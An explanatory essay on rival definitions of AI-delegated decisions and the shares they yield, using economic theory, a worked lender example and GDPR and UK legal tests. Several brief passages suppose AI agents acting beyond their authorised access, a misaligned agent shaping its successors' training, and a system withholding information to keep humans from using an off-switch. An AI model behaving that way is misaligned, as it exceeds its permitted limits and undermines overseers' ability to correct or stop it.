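# What counts as a decision delegated to an AI system: rival definitions and the shares they produce

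## What it means to delegate a decision to an AI system

Delegation means handing over work, or the right to make a choice, to another party. Firms and public bodies now delegate to artificial intelligence (AI) as well as to people. Some of these systems are AI agents, which have tools that let them take actions such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. Reports on the extent of this delegation usually give a share, such as the percentage of a firm's decisions that AI makes. To interpret the share, a reader has to know what the firm counted as a decision and what it counted as AI making one.

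Many published figures do not separate decisions that AI makes from decisions it only advises on. In a survey by Confluent, a data-streaming software company, 62% of British business leaders said they use AI to make the majority of their decisions, according to ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*. But a Confluent vice-president, commenting on the result, described AI as a voice that "offers clear recommendations", which falls short of making the decision. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, surveyed for the software company SAS, said agents play some decision-making role in their organisations. A respondent might have said yes because of a single agent that sorts incoming email. Deloitte cites a forecast that AI agents will have "augmented or automated" half of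 business decisions by 2027, a phrase that covers both advice and replacement.

Upstart, which runs an American online loan marketplace, reports that 91% of loans on its platform were "fully automated" in the first half of 2026. Its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, defines these as loans "originated end-to-end with no human involvement required by the Company", and divides them by the number of loans originated in the period. On a plain reading, only work by Upstart's own staff counts as human involvement, so a loan handled by an employee of a partner bank could still count as fully automated. The process also includes checks on income and identity, so a loan would presumably not count if an Upstart employee had to look at a payslip, even if a model alone had approved the credit and set the price. The 91% may therefore understate how often a model alone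 decides on credit.

### Recommendation, approval, execution and review

A decision, as used here, is a choice among options, including doing nothing, that commits a person or an organisation to one of them. Organisations rarely make decisions in one step. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) split the process into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They argued that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial risk keep ratification and monitoring separate from initiation and implementation, as a check on those decision-makers.

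The same steps apply to AI systems under plainer names. A system makes a recommendation when it proposes an option. Approval, or human sign-off, is a person's consent to a particular action before it takes effect. Execution is carrying out the action. Review is checking it afterwards, with the power to correct or undo it. If a shop checks one in fifty of its automated refunds at the end of the month, it is reviewing a sample of refunds but approving none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, treats recommending and executing as different responsibilities because permission to act directly removes an opportunity to look at the action first.

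Automation researchers have long used scales with several levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, through car makers' levels of driving automation, to the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names each level after the user's role. An operator directs everything, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, a consultant gives preferences and advice when the agent asks, an approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or requests consent to a consequential action, and an observer can watch the logs and press an off-switch. The paper treats the level as a design choice separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step.

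None of these scales yields a share by itself, because someone still has to decide where on the scale delegation begins. That is awkward at the approver level, where a single session can include one decision the user signs off on and many the agent makes alone. For example, an agent might, without asking, search databases, choose a dataset and discard sources it cannot open, and then ask the user to confirm the format of the final report.

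### The task and the authority to choose

A person can delegate a task without delegating the decisions it involves. For example, someone who tells a program to send a particular invoice to a particular customer on Friday delegates only the work. If they instead tell an agent to sort out the overdue accounts, they also delegate decisions such as whom to chase first and whether to offer anyone a discount.

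*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what "that also incorporates transfer of authority, responsibility, accountability", together with clear roles and boundaries, clear intent and ways of establishing trust. Splitting a job into pieces and assigning them does not meet this definition. The paper separates open-ended delegation, in which an agent has authority to break an objective into parts and pursue its own sub-goals, from atomic execution, in which the agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task and has little choice.

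The full definition would be very strict as a rule for counting, and it was proposed as a standard for delegating well. Authority can pass to an AI system quite easily, but accountability, in the sense of having to answer for the outcome, mostly cannot. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that a human scientist considers what a mistake would do to their own future, whereas after an AI system's mistake "the response happens around the system", among the people who run it. If a decision counted as delegated only when accountability moved too, the share of decisions delegated to AI would be close to zero. Existing counts look only at authority, that is, at who or what settled the choice.

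People can also delegate authority without meaning to. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation narrowly, as the transfer of authority to execute a task, but notes that people's vague instructions leave agents considerable discretion over how to do the work. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, describes delegation at several stages of an organisation's decisions, not just execution, up to one where agents distribute and synchronise the work of several other actors. An agent at that stage may never place an order itself, so counting the orders agents place would miss this delegation.

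### Three rival definitions

Under the simplest definition, the no-sign-off definition, a decision is delegated if the system's output takes effect without a person approving that case. For example, a customer complains about a broken kettle, and the system checks the order and issues a refund without any employee seeing the claim. The decision counts as delegated even though people designed the refund process and may review a sample of refunds later. Most cases are easy to classify because a log shows whether anyone approved them. The drawback is that any click of approval counts as a human decision.

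The rubber-stamp definition covers the same cases, plus those in which a person approves the system's recommendation without judging the case. A loan officer who sees "decline" on the screen, signs, and moves to the next file has formally made the decision, but this definition counts it as delegated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists what a reviewer needs for approval to work as a safeguard: adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. An officer who lacks these contributes little beyond a signature. Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by disengaged users. They compare an agent that can earn revenue entirely on its own with one that needs a user's simple approval to do so, and judge the risks to be similar. The no-sign-off definition would count only the first agent's decisions as delegated.

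A person can also lose control of a decision before signing off on it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of AI in managerial decisions, points out that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs controls the information and initiative that give real control, even while the manager keeps the decision rights. For example, a manager may carefully weigh three suppliers but never consider a fourth because the system left it off the list.

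The rubber-stamp definition is hard to apply because logs record that an officer signed but seldom whether the officer considered the case. Observers have to infer this from the time spent on each file or from the override rate, the share of reviewed recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects. A low override rate is equally consistent with a careless reviewer and a careful reviewer working with a good model.

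The third candidate is within-limits execution, in which the system acts alone within bounds that a person set in advance, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted actions. For example, a purchasing agent may buy office supplies up to a monthly cap, and the office manager sees only the total. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, describes a user called Alice who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission expires at the end of that period, and Alice remains the accountable owner throughout.

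Whether Alice delegated the trades is open to dispute. On one view, she made the decision when she set the cap and the window, and the agent merely applied it. On another, she only capped the possible loss and left every actual choice to the agent. The answer seems to depend on how much room the limits leave. An instruction to reorder the same paper from the same supplier at list price leaves almost none, while $50,000 of trading leaves a great deal. A count that records only "within limits: yes" puts both in the same category.

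The definitions overlap only partly. The refund and the office supplies count under the no-sign-off definition, while the loan officer's signature counts only under the rubber-stamp definition. The definitions also differ on actions that nobody permitted. If an agent uses technical access that goes beyond its authorisation, it acts without sign-off but outside any limits a person set. A no-sign-off count would include that action, but a count of within-limits execution would omit it, even though it may be the one the firm most needs to know about.

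The choice of definition matters most to people who worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how people could lose control without an outright seizure, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" to save time or money. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) applies the worry to AI research, where a misaligned agent with an employee's permissions could influence the training of its successors. In both cases, the system would be using authority that people had already given it. If people have given away much of that authority through approvals they didn't think about, a count that treats every signature as a human decision understates how much they have delegated.

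### Unit, denominator, weight and classifier

Two firms could agree on a definition and still report very different shares, because the count also depends on other choices, including the unit counted as one decision, which may be an action, a session, a case, a transaction or a unit of money. Upstart offers a revolving credit line from which a customer can draw many times. It counts each draw as one origination in its loan count, but leaves the product out of its automation figure because, it says, later draws "do not represent additional automation". If it had included the draws, and they had gone through without staff, the automation percentage would have risen without the models gaining any authority.

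AI agents make it harder to choose what unit to count. Tomašev and colleagues note that a request can be fine-grained or coarse, and that an agent given a coarse one may have to break it down and may assign the pieces to other agents. A request for a market report is then one delegation by the user but may involve hundreds of actions by several systems. Counting actions also gives too much weight to trivial work. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs unsupervised in the background all day. It would dominate a count of unsupervised actions without deciding anything important.

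The share of decisions delegated to AI also depends on the denominator. A firm can divide by all its decisions or only by those that involve AI, and the second choice can produce a very high share from very little use. For example, a hospital that let software issue every report on chest X-rays, and used AI for nothing else, could truthfully say that 100% of its AI-assisted reports were automated. Dividing by all decisions is more informative in principle, but the firm would need a record of every decision its staff make.

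Upstart's denominator includes only loans that went ahead, although refusing a loan is also a decision. Upstart's conversion rate, the number of loans divided by the number of rate inquiries it estimates to be legitimate, was 19.2% in the same six months, so about four in five inquiries ended without a loan. That rate does not separate people who did not take an offer from people the models turned down. If the models refuse applicants without help from staff, the automated share of all credit decisions could be above 91%.

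Weighting by stakes has the opposite effect. On Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management said that "more than one quarter" of home loans in that period were fully automated. For home and car loans, Upstart counts automation only up to approval, because local rules and outside dependencies require human action before funding. A borrower who puts up a house has more to lose than one who takes a small personal loan, yet each loan counts once. The average loan across the platform was about $7,800 in the first half of 2026, which suggests that most of the loans counted are small. Weighting by dollars would probably lower the automated share, though how far depends on which loans the staff handle.

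Money is only one possible weight. Tomašev and colleagues list criticality, which is how severe the consequences are if the task goes wrong, and reversibility, which is how far the effects can be undone. Drafting an email is reversible and sending it to an outsider is not, so a count that gives both the same weight is a poor measure of exposure. Any such weighting requires judgement, whereas two people can repeat a plain count of cases and get the same answer.

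The share of decisions counted as delegated also depends on who classifies them. In Deloitte's 2026 survey of more than 1,000 US business-to-business suppliers and buyers, 72% of suppliers called their sales processes mostly or highly automated, and 47% of buyers agreed. Both groups could be right, because a supplier knows about the software behind the quotation, while a buyer may remember the salesperson who called to explain it. Incentives also matter. A lender that advertises its automation gains from a high figure, and a firm that wants to avoid rules on automated decisions gains from a low one.

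An AI agent partly determines which of its actions a person is asked to approve. At the approver level, a user can list in advance the actions that need consent, but the agent has to recognise which other actions are consequential enough to ask about, and Feng and colleagues expect this to be difficult. The number of approvals in the agent's log therefore depends partly on its own judgement. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy at which each may run. A certificate would limit an agent's behaviour in advance, but whoever holds the logs would still have to count what it did.

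## Theories of who holds authority, and the formulas they give

Well before AI agents existed, economists had a theory of how people come to approve decisions without judging them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They were writing about people in firms, where shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives may approve whatever projects their divisions propose.

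### Why a superior signs what she has not judged

The model has a superior and a subordinate, both people, whom economists call the principal and the agent. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first all the projects look alike, and at least one is so bad that neither would want to pick blindly. The superior's favourite project would earn her B. The subordinate's favourite, which may be a different one, would give him a private benefit, perhaps because it involves less work or helps his career. Congruence, written α, measures how far their interests coincide. If his favourite goes ahead, she can expect to earn αB.

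The superior keeps the right to decide, and then both of them investigate. She learns what every project is worth with probability E, and he does with probability e. A higher probability costs more effort. If he has learned the payoffs, he proposes his favourite, and then she chooses. If she has learned them too, she takes her own favourite, whatever he proposed. If she has not, she signs his proposal, because it earns her αB on average, while a project she picked blindly could be the bad one. He then has real authority over the choice, although she still has all the formal authority. Her expected payoff is:

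E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort

The first term covers the cases she judges, and the second covers those she "rubber-stamps", to use Aghion and Tirole's word. Signing is her best option in those cases, so a rubber stamp doesn't prove carelessness.

She investigates up to the point where the gain from learning a little more equals its cost:

(1 − αe) × B = the marginal cost of her effort

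The left side shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or his interests move closer to hers, so she investigates less. If the subordinate is an AI system, better recommendations have the same effect, and officers who respond sensibly to a good model will look at fewer files. Aghion and Tirole show that she also checks less when a decision is urgent or when she has many subordinates. With many subordinates, she finds it harder to spare an extra hour for any one of them, so she learns less about each. A lender that doubled the number of files per officer would therefore shift real authority towards its software without changing the software or the rule that an officer must sign.

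### What an override rate leaves open

A log of approvals mixes cases the superior judged with cases she did not. In a simplified version of the model, she and her subordinate have the same favourite with probability α, and when their favourites differ, his earns her nothing. She judges a share E of his proposals, agreeing with a share E × α and overruling a share E × (1 − α). She signs the remaining share, 1 − E, without judging them. The log lists the overrulings separately but counts both kinds of signed proposal together as approvals.

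An override rate of 5% is therefore compatible with very different amounts of review. If interests coincide 95% of the time, she must have judged every proposal, because 1 × 0.05 is 5%. If they coincide half the time, she judged 10% of the proposals and signed the rest unread, a rubber-stamp share of 90%, because 0.1 × 0.5 is also 5%. An observer needs a separate measure of α or E to tell these cases apart. For an AI system, α can stand for the share of recommendations that a person would agree with after judging the case. Disagreement may then come from the model's errors as well as from conflicting aims.

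Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting overrulings, using questionnaires, or examining whom the decisions benefit. They add that the count needs a correction for self-censorship, because a subordinate who knows his preferred option will be rejected may not propose it. Similarly, if a lender retrains its model on officers' past overrides, the model will recommend fewer of the loans that officers reject. The override rate will then fall because the officers have gained influence over the recommendations, so a falling rate need not mean that they have lost control.

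A superior may also judge a proposal, prefer an alternative and still let the proposal through. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for intervening only in important matters so that their subordinates keep showing initiative. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping, but the two look the same in a log. The rubber-stamp definition would exclude such a case because the superior did judge the proposal, even though the subordinate got his way.

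Override rates also depend on how hard it is to override. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares two ways of using an AI system that recommends who should do which work. In one, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any departure from them. A firm that moved from the first arrangement to the second would probably record fewer overrides with the same software.

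*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds to the earlier conditions for a meaningful approval that the person must be able to request further checks. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an officer who cannot see the evidence has an E of zero, and one who cannot override also lacks formal authority.

The subordinate can influence E by withholding information from his superior. Aghion and Tirole find that he does better this way when their interests differ enough, because an informed superior may overrule him. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this to AI systems that act strategically, and asks what incentive such a system would have to give a person the information needed to use an off-switch. If a system did withhold information, officers would approve more of its recommendations because the files would contain less information.

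Aghion and Tirole also analyse a superior who hands over formal authority and then cannot overrule the subordinate. That seldom describes AI, since a firm can usually switch its software off. Their intermediate case, contingent delegation, is closer. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can stop or reverse the action later at a cost. She reverses it only when the loss from letting it stand exceeds that cost. A shop might find that an automated refund for a kettle was a mistake and still let it stand, because recovering the money would cost more than the kettle. A low reversal rate therefore does not show that people agreed with the decisions.

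### Delegation as a set of permitted choices

The theory of within-limits execution began with Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s and 1980s, including *On The Theory of Delegation*. In the standard version, an expert knows something that the superior does not, their aims differ, and the superior cannot use bonuses or fines to align them. She can only choose a delegation set, a list or range of permitted decisions from which the expert chooses freely. A wider set makes more use of the expert's knowledge but gives the expert's differing aims more influence over the decision. A judge fixes a delegation set when telling a jury which verdicts it may return, as does a firm when it gives its salespeople a minimum price.

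Suppose a lender lets a system set customers' credit lines. The right line for a customer, which only the system can work out, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. The system always sets the line $1,000 higher than the lender would like. If the lender's loss grows with the square of the error, the best cap is $9,000. A cap affects only the customers whose lines it lowers, and the best cap equals the average right line among those customers. A $9,000 cap lowers the line of everyone whose right line is above $8,000, and the average right line in that group is $9,000. The lender accepts the extra $1,000 for everyone else because it cannot remove the excess without also losing the system's knowledge.

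In this example, the system sets the line freely for 80% of customers, and the cap fixes it for the other 20%. If the system overshot by $2,000, the best cap would be $8,000 and would fix the line for 40%. All lines would be within the cap in both cases, so the share fixed by the cap is a better guide to how much choice the system has. A firm could calculate that share from its own logs by counting the decisions that land exactly on the cap.

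Economists have since found that in many settings the best set is a simple range like the one above. Ball and Gao (2024) consider an expert who must make an effort to become informed. The best set may then cap high decisions and also leave a gap in the middle, around the decision the expert would choose without investigating. Ruling out that decision gives the expert a reason to find out more. So limits can affect how well the expert decides, as well as how much damage a bad decision can do.

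In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) apply a similar idea to AI agents. They define a delegation envelope as a set of actions that people have authorised in advance. An action falls inside the envelope if it passes four tests: it fits what the user asked for, it rests on admissible evidence, it follows a permitted procedure, and it is within the agent's institutional authority. Their example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Within those limits, it can hold a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It must ask about an increase close to the cap and get approval before it changes an international trip.

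Armesto and Kolb point out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. Their measure of how long an agent takes to reach an authorised action therefore ends either when a person ratifies an action or when an action falls inside the envelope of approved rules. On that basis, both kinds of action would count as authorised by people, but only the second counts as delegated under the no-sign-off definition. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not tested it on a deployed system. They also note that "authorised" means only that an action conforms to the policy in force, which may be a bad one.

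Envelopes are harder to apply when it is uncertain whether an action passes the tests. In a second version, an action is inside the envelope if the probability that it passes all four tests is high enough, and the threshold rises with the severity of the action. If the agent's own model estimates that probability, the agent helps decide whether it is within its limits. Armesto and Kolb also show that a series of permitted steps can add up to a prohibited one. An institution might allow a user to draft a payment instruction and to approve a payment, but not to do both in the same workflow. A count that checked each action separately would miss the breach, because every step is within limits.

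*Overlaying Governance* (2026), on access controls for agents, lists several forms of delegation. Full delegation lets an agent act for a user without constraints. Other forms restrict the agent to some of the user's permissions, to certain conditions or to a period of time. Others limit how far the agent can pass authority to other agents, or require several people to approve. Alice's trading permission, described earlier, combines two of these restrictions.

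### Scales of automation

The definitions so far sort each decision into one of two groups. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, used degrees instead, and their ten levels remain the best-known scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, give a widely used version:

| Level | What the computer does |
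|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
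| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person |

The no-sign-off definition counts decisions at level 6 and above as delegated, because at level 6 an action goes ahead without approval if the person stays silent. But an attentive person with a veto may have more control than someone who signs everything at level 5. Reporting the number of decisions at each level lets readers who would draw the line elsewhere calculate their own share.

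According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), designers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine. Researchers later turned to intermediate levels of automation to keep operators involved, so that they would stay aware of the situation and perform better when they had to step in.

The levels are ranks, though, and the distance between consecutive levels is not constant. A firm that made half its decisions at level 1 and half at level 9 would average 5, the same as a firm whose staff approved every action. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation can differ across four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A single level would hide these differences in, for example, a hospital system that collected and interpreted test results on its own but left the choice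 of treatment to a doctor.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute, to define three kinds of human involvement. They model a person as an outside source that a machine consults, and call a consultation a real query if the person's answer could change the set of possible outputs. Stopping the machine does not count as an output. In trivial monitoring there are no real queries, and the person can only let the process continue or halt it. In an endpoint action there is exactly one real query, and the person's answer is the output. In involved interaction there is more than one, and the person and machine take turns.

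Their example is a car's route planner. A driver who can only accept or reject a single proposed route is monitoring trivially. Picking one of several routes the planner offers is an endpoint action. If the driver helps choose the destination, timing and stops, the interaction is involved.

The test catches some arrangements that look like human control on paper. If every answer an officer could give leads to the same result, the officer has not decided anything. But the exclusion of stopping fits lending poorly, because an officer who can only sign or block a proposed loan counts as a trivial monitor, even though blocking leaves the applicant without the money. The scheme also considers only what a person could change, so an officer who is free to approve or refuse but always follows the screen still performs an endpoint action.

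Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to sort real systems into these types. A system that asks a user 20 yes-or-no questions seems to involve the user closely, but in principle the user could give the same input with one choice from a list of about a million combinations. An inspector would also need to confirm that the machine does not ignore or invert the answers.

The supply-chain paper *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* replaces levels with a continuous score between 0 and 1:

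Autonomy score = w₁ × (tasks the agent created itself ÷ all tasks) + w₂ × (1 − tasks with a consultation ÷ all tasks)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The second fraction is a consultation rate, so the second term rises as the agent asks for help or approval less often. To keep conditions constant, the researchers tested the score in a simulation where the "user" was a simple function that approved every request. An agent that asked about everything would have scored low on autonomy there, even though nobody judged its requests. The no-sign-off definition has the same weakness.

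### The formulas applied to one lender

An invented lender shows how much the definitions differ. It receives 1,000 applications. The system decides 200 alone, officers decide 100 without the system, and for the other 700 the system makes a recommendation and an officer signs the decision. Officers override 35 of the 700 recommendations (5%) and approve the other 665, 490 of them in less than 30 seconds each. The average amount is $2,000 for applications the system decides alone, $20,000 for those with a recommendation, and $100,000 for those officers decide without the system, for a total of $24.4 million.

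In the formulas, N is the number of applications, and A is the number that the system decides without sign-off. S is the number of recommendations that officers approve, and F is the number of those approved in less than 30 seconds. R is the number of automatic decisions that only apply a rule written by an officer, which is 150 here. D is the number of outcomes that would have been different without the system.

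| What counts as delegated | Formula | Share of applications | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign-off | A ÷ N | 20% | 1.6% |
| No sign-off, plus fast approvals | (A + F) ÷ N | 69% | 41.8% |
| No sign-off, plus all approvals | (A + S) ÷ N | 86.5% | 56.1% |
| No sign-off, minus rule-based cases | (A − R) ÷ N | 5% | 0.4% |
| Counterfactual influence | D ÷ N | 14.5% | 8.9% |

In the money column, each case is assumed to be of average size for its group. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same lender has 100 decisions at level 1, 700 at level 5 and 200 at level 7 or above. The share of applications counted as delegated runs from 5% to 86.5%, although the software and the officers are the same in every row.

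#### Fast approvals

The share rises from 20% to 69% because the 490 fast approvals are counted as approvals made without judgement. But an experienced officer may need only a few seconds to recognise a clear case, or may have read the file before opening the approval screen. A slow approval may just mean that the officer took a break. Moving the cut-off to 20 or 60 seconds would change the share, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

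Aghion and Tirole's model allows a rough check. Suppose the lender also knows that officers working without the recommendation would have reached the system's answer in 560 of the 700 cases, or 80%. If officers who judge a case disagree with the system 20% of the time, a 5% override rate implies that they judged a quarter of the cases, since 0.25 × 0.2 is 5%. They would then have signed the other 525 without judging them, making the rubber-stamp share (200 + 525) ÷ 1,000, or 72.5%.

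That is close to 69% if officers choose at random which cases to judge. If they concentrate on doubtful files, where they might disagree half the time, judging 70 cases would produce 35 overrides. The number signed blind would rise to 630 and the share to 83%.

Counting every approval as a delegated decision gives 86.5%, which is best treated as an upper limit because it includes cases that an officer studied for an hour before agreeing. The share also rises as a careful officer and an accurate system agree more often, even though the officer is working just as hard.

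#### Rules written by officers

The 5% figure counts the 150 rule-based cases as human decisions, which is reasonable if the rule settles the outcome from plain facts. For example, if officers decide that the lender will refuse anyone whose income is below a certain amount, the software only compares two numbers. The system then decides only the other 50 cases, in which it weighs up the applicant.

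The argument is weaker if the officers' rule is to approve every applicant who scores above 700 and a model produces the score, because the model then determines who clears the officers' cut-off. If all 150 cases were like this, the share would arguably go back to 20%. An auditor would have to look at the rule's inputs as well as who wrote it.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that AI agents shift the gap between formal authority and actual control to the people who design and configure them. The paper bases this partly on the view that an agent has no interest of its own in gaining authority, which researchers worried about misaligned AI would dispute. Its point about configuration still applies to the lender. If a software vendor chose the cut-off and the officers accepted the default, the 150 decisions would still be rule-based, but the officers would hardly have made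 them. If the system itself had suggested the cut-off, the officers' rule would be another recommendation that somebody approved, and that one approval would have decided all 150 cases.

#### Counterfactual influence

To find D, the lender has to compare what happened with what its officers would have done alone. The officers would have made the same decision as the system in 160 of the 200 automatic cases, so the system changed 40 outcomes. In the recommendation group, they would have disagreed with the system in 140 cases but overrode it in only 35. If recommendations can only move officers towards the system's decision, the system changed the other 105, and D is (40 + 105) ÷ 1,000, or 14.5%.

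The 14.5% figure depends on the assumption about the pull. Some officers may dislike being told what to do and reject a recommendation they would otherwise have agreed with. If all 35 overrides were of this kind, the recommendations would have changed those 35 outcomes and all 140 on which officers would otherwise have disagreed. The total would be (40 + 175) ÷ 1,000, or 21.5%. So for yes-or-no decisions, 14.5% is the lowest figure these data allow.

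Counterfactual influence is the only formula here that can capture a system's effect on officers who judge carefully, such as when it steers them towards certain facts. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can see what an officer would have done without a recommendation they have already read. The lender could give similar cases to officers with and without recommendations, but it would have to repeat the experiment, because officers who work with a system for years may come to judge as it does. Their unaided answers would then match the system's more often, so measured influence would fall even as they grew more dependent on the system.

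Low counterfactual influence does not mean that people have kept authority, either. If the system decided all 1,000 applications alone and always matched what the officers would have decided, its counterfactual influence would be zero, but a faulty update the next day could still affect every decision. In that case, the no-sign-off share is more informative about what an AI system could do in the future, while counterfactual influence better shows how much AI has changed lending so far.

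The result also depends on the comparison. The new system might show very little change when compared with an older scoring formula instead of unaided officers.

#### Weighting by money

The system alone decides a fifth of the applications but only $400,000 of the $24.4 million, because the lender gives it the smallest loans. Counterfactual influence is lower than the no-sign-off share when the lender counts applications (14.5% against 20%) but higher when it counts dollars (8.9% against 1.6%). Most of the outcomes that the system changed were in the recommendation group, where loans are ten times as large.

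Weighting decisions by money works poorly for some purposes. A few very large loans can dominate the result, and being refused a $2,000 loan may matter more to a family than being refused a $100,000 loan does to a company.

#### Who sorts the applications

The lender also has to sort the applications into the three groups before anyone decides them. If the system does the sorting, it determines which applicants get a person's attention, including the 100 whose cases an officer decides unaided. All the formulas above treat those 100 as purely human decisions. A lender could count each sorting as a separate decision, but that would double the number of decisions to 2,000, and every share in the table would have to be recalculated.

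## Legal tests for an automated decision, and how many decisions each one covers

Most laws on automated decisions use a few words, such as "solely" or "principal basis", to define how much the lender's officer must do before a decision counts as the officer's own. A regulator would treat the decisions on 200 of the invented lender's 1,000 applications as automated under the narrowest wording, and about 900 under the widest.

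### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) identified three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

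Read literally, "solely" in Article 22 gives the no-sign-off definition, but the article covers a different set of cases. It applies only to decisions about a person, so it excludes an agent that orders office supplies or rewrites a firm's code, however freely the agent acts. A refund for a kettle is probably too minor to count. The article does not require AI, so a tally under it would include many decisions made by ordinary software. A program that compares an applicant's income with a fixed minimum is automated processing, so the lender's 150 rule-based decisions count alongside the 50 in which the system weighed up the applicant.

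The CJEU reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This review comes after the decision, which remains automated if the person never asks for review.

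A firm can also avoid Article 22 by putting a person into the process, which gives it a reason to add one who does very little. European data protection authorities anticipated this. Their guidelines on the article bar a firm from escaping the rules by "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight to be more than "a token gesture" (quoted in the Dutch regulator's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). This reading moves "solely" from the no-sign-off definition towards the rubber-stamp definition without changing the article's text.

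### Human involvement that counts

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the test in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on recruitment. A person must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate is not meaningfully involved.

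The ICO illustrates this with a hiring manager who sees each candidate's answers and a score of red, amber or green. The manager looks closely at the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time, and the decisions on green candidates as human, even though the software and manager were the same. Decisions therefore have to be counted candidate by candidate, and a firm that calls its whole process "human-led" has not shown which of its decisions were solely automated. Most of the employers the ICO engaged with had assumed they were only using decision support.

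The test also partly settles how to treat within-limits execution. People design the scoring models and choose the weights, but the ICO does not count this as involvement in the decision, because the design work happens long before anyone applies and cannot alter a specific outcome. By that reasoning, the officers who wrote the lender's rules did not take the 150 decisions that followed from them. The ICO acknowledges that some employers use algorithms to filter candidates by specific criteria set in advance, but it does not explain how far that changes the answer.

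If all 490 of the lender's fast approvals involved no meaningful human review, the UK test would cover 690 applications, or 69%. UK law does not forbid these decisions. An employer or lender can either make human involvement meaningful in every case or keep the automation and apply safeguards. Only the first choice lowers the count of automated decisions, so two compliant firms could report very different shares.

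The Dutch regulator's draft goes into more detail about what a reviewer needs. It mainly covers the reviewer's own qualities, the technology, the process and the governance around them. Reviewers should be able to consider all the relevant facts, including ones the algorithm never received. For example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. According to the draft, if reviewers can't take such facts into account, the decision may still be solely automated. Workload, timing, the order in which information appears on the screen, and the authority to overrule the algorithm also matter.

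Another of the draft's examples is a firm that assesses claims for insurers and instructs both its algorithm's designers and its human assessors not to favour policyholders too often. Because of that instruction, an assessor there might read every file and still have little discretion. Measuring the time spent per file would not reveal this.

The regulator published the final guidelines in July 2025. *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025), a Dutch government news item, describes their aim as ensuring that human intervention serves a practical purpose and is not merely symbolic. The regulator does not offer the guidelines as a checklist, and it accepts that human reviewers have their own biases.

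Most of these criteria describe working conditions. A lender could give its officers training, time, full files and the authority to refuse, and the officers might still sign 490 recommendations in under 30 seconds each. Someone has to measure whether they judged the cases.

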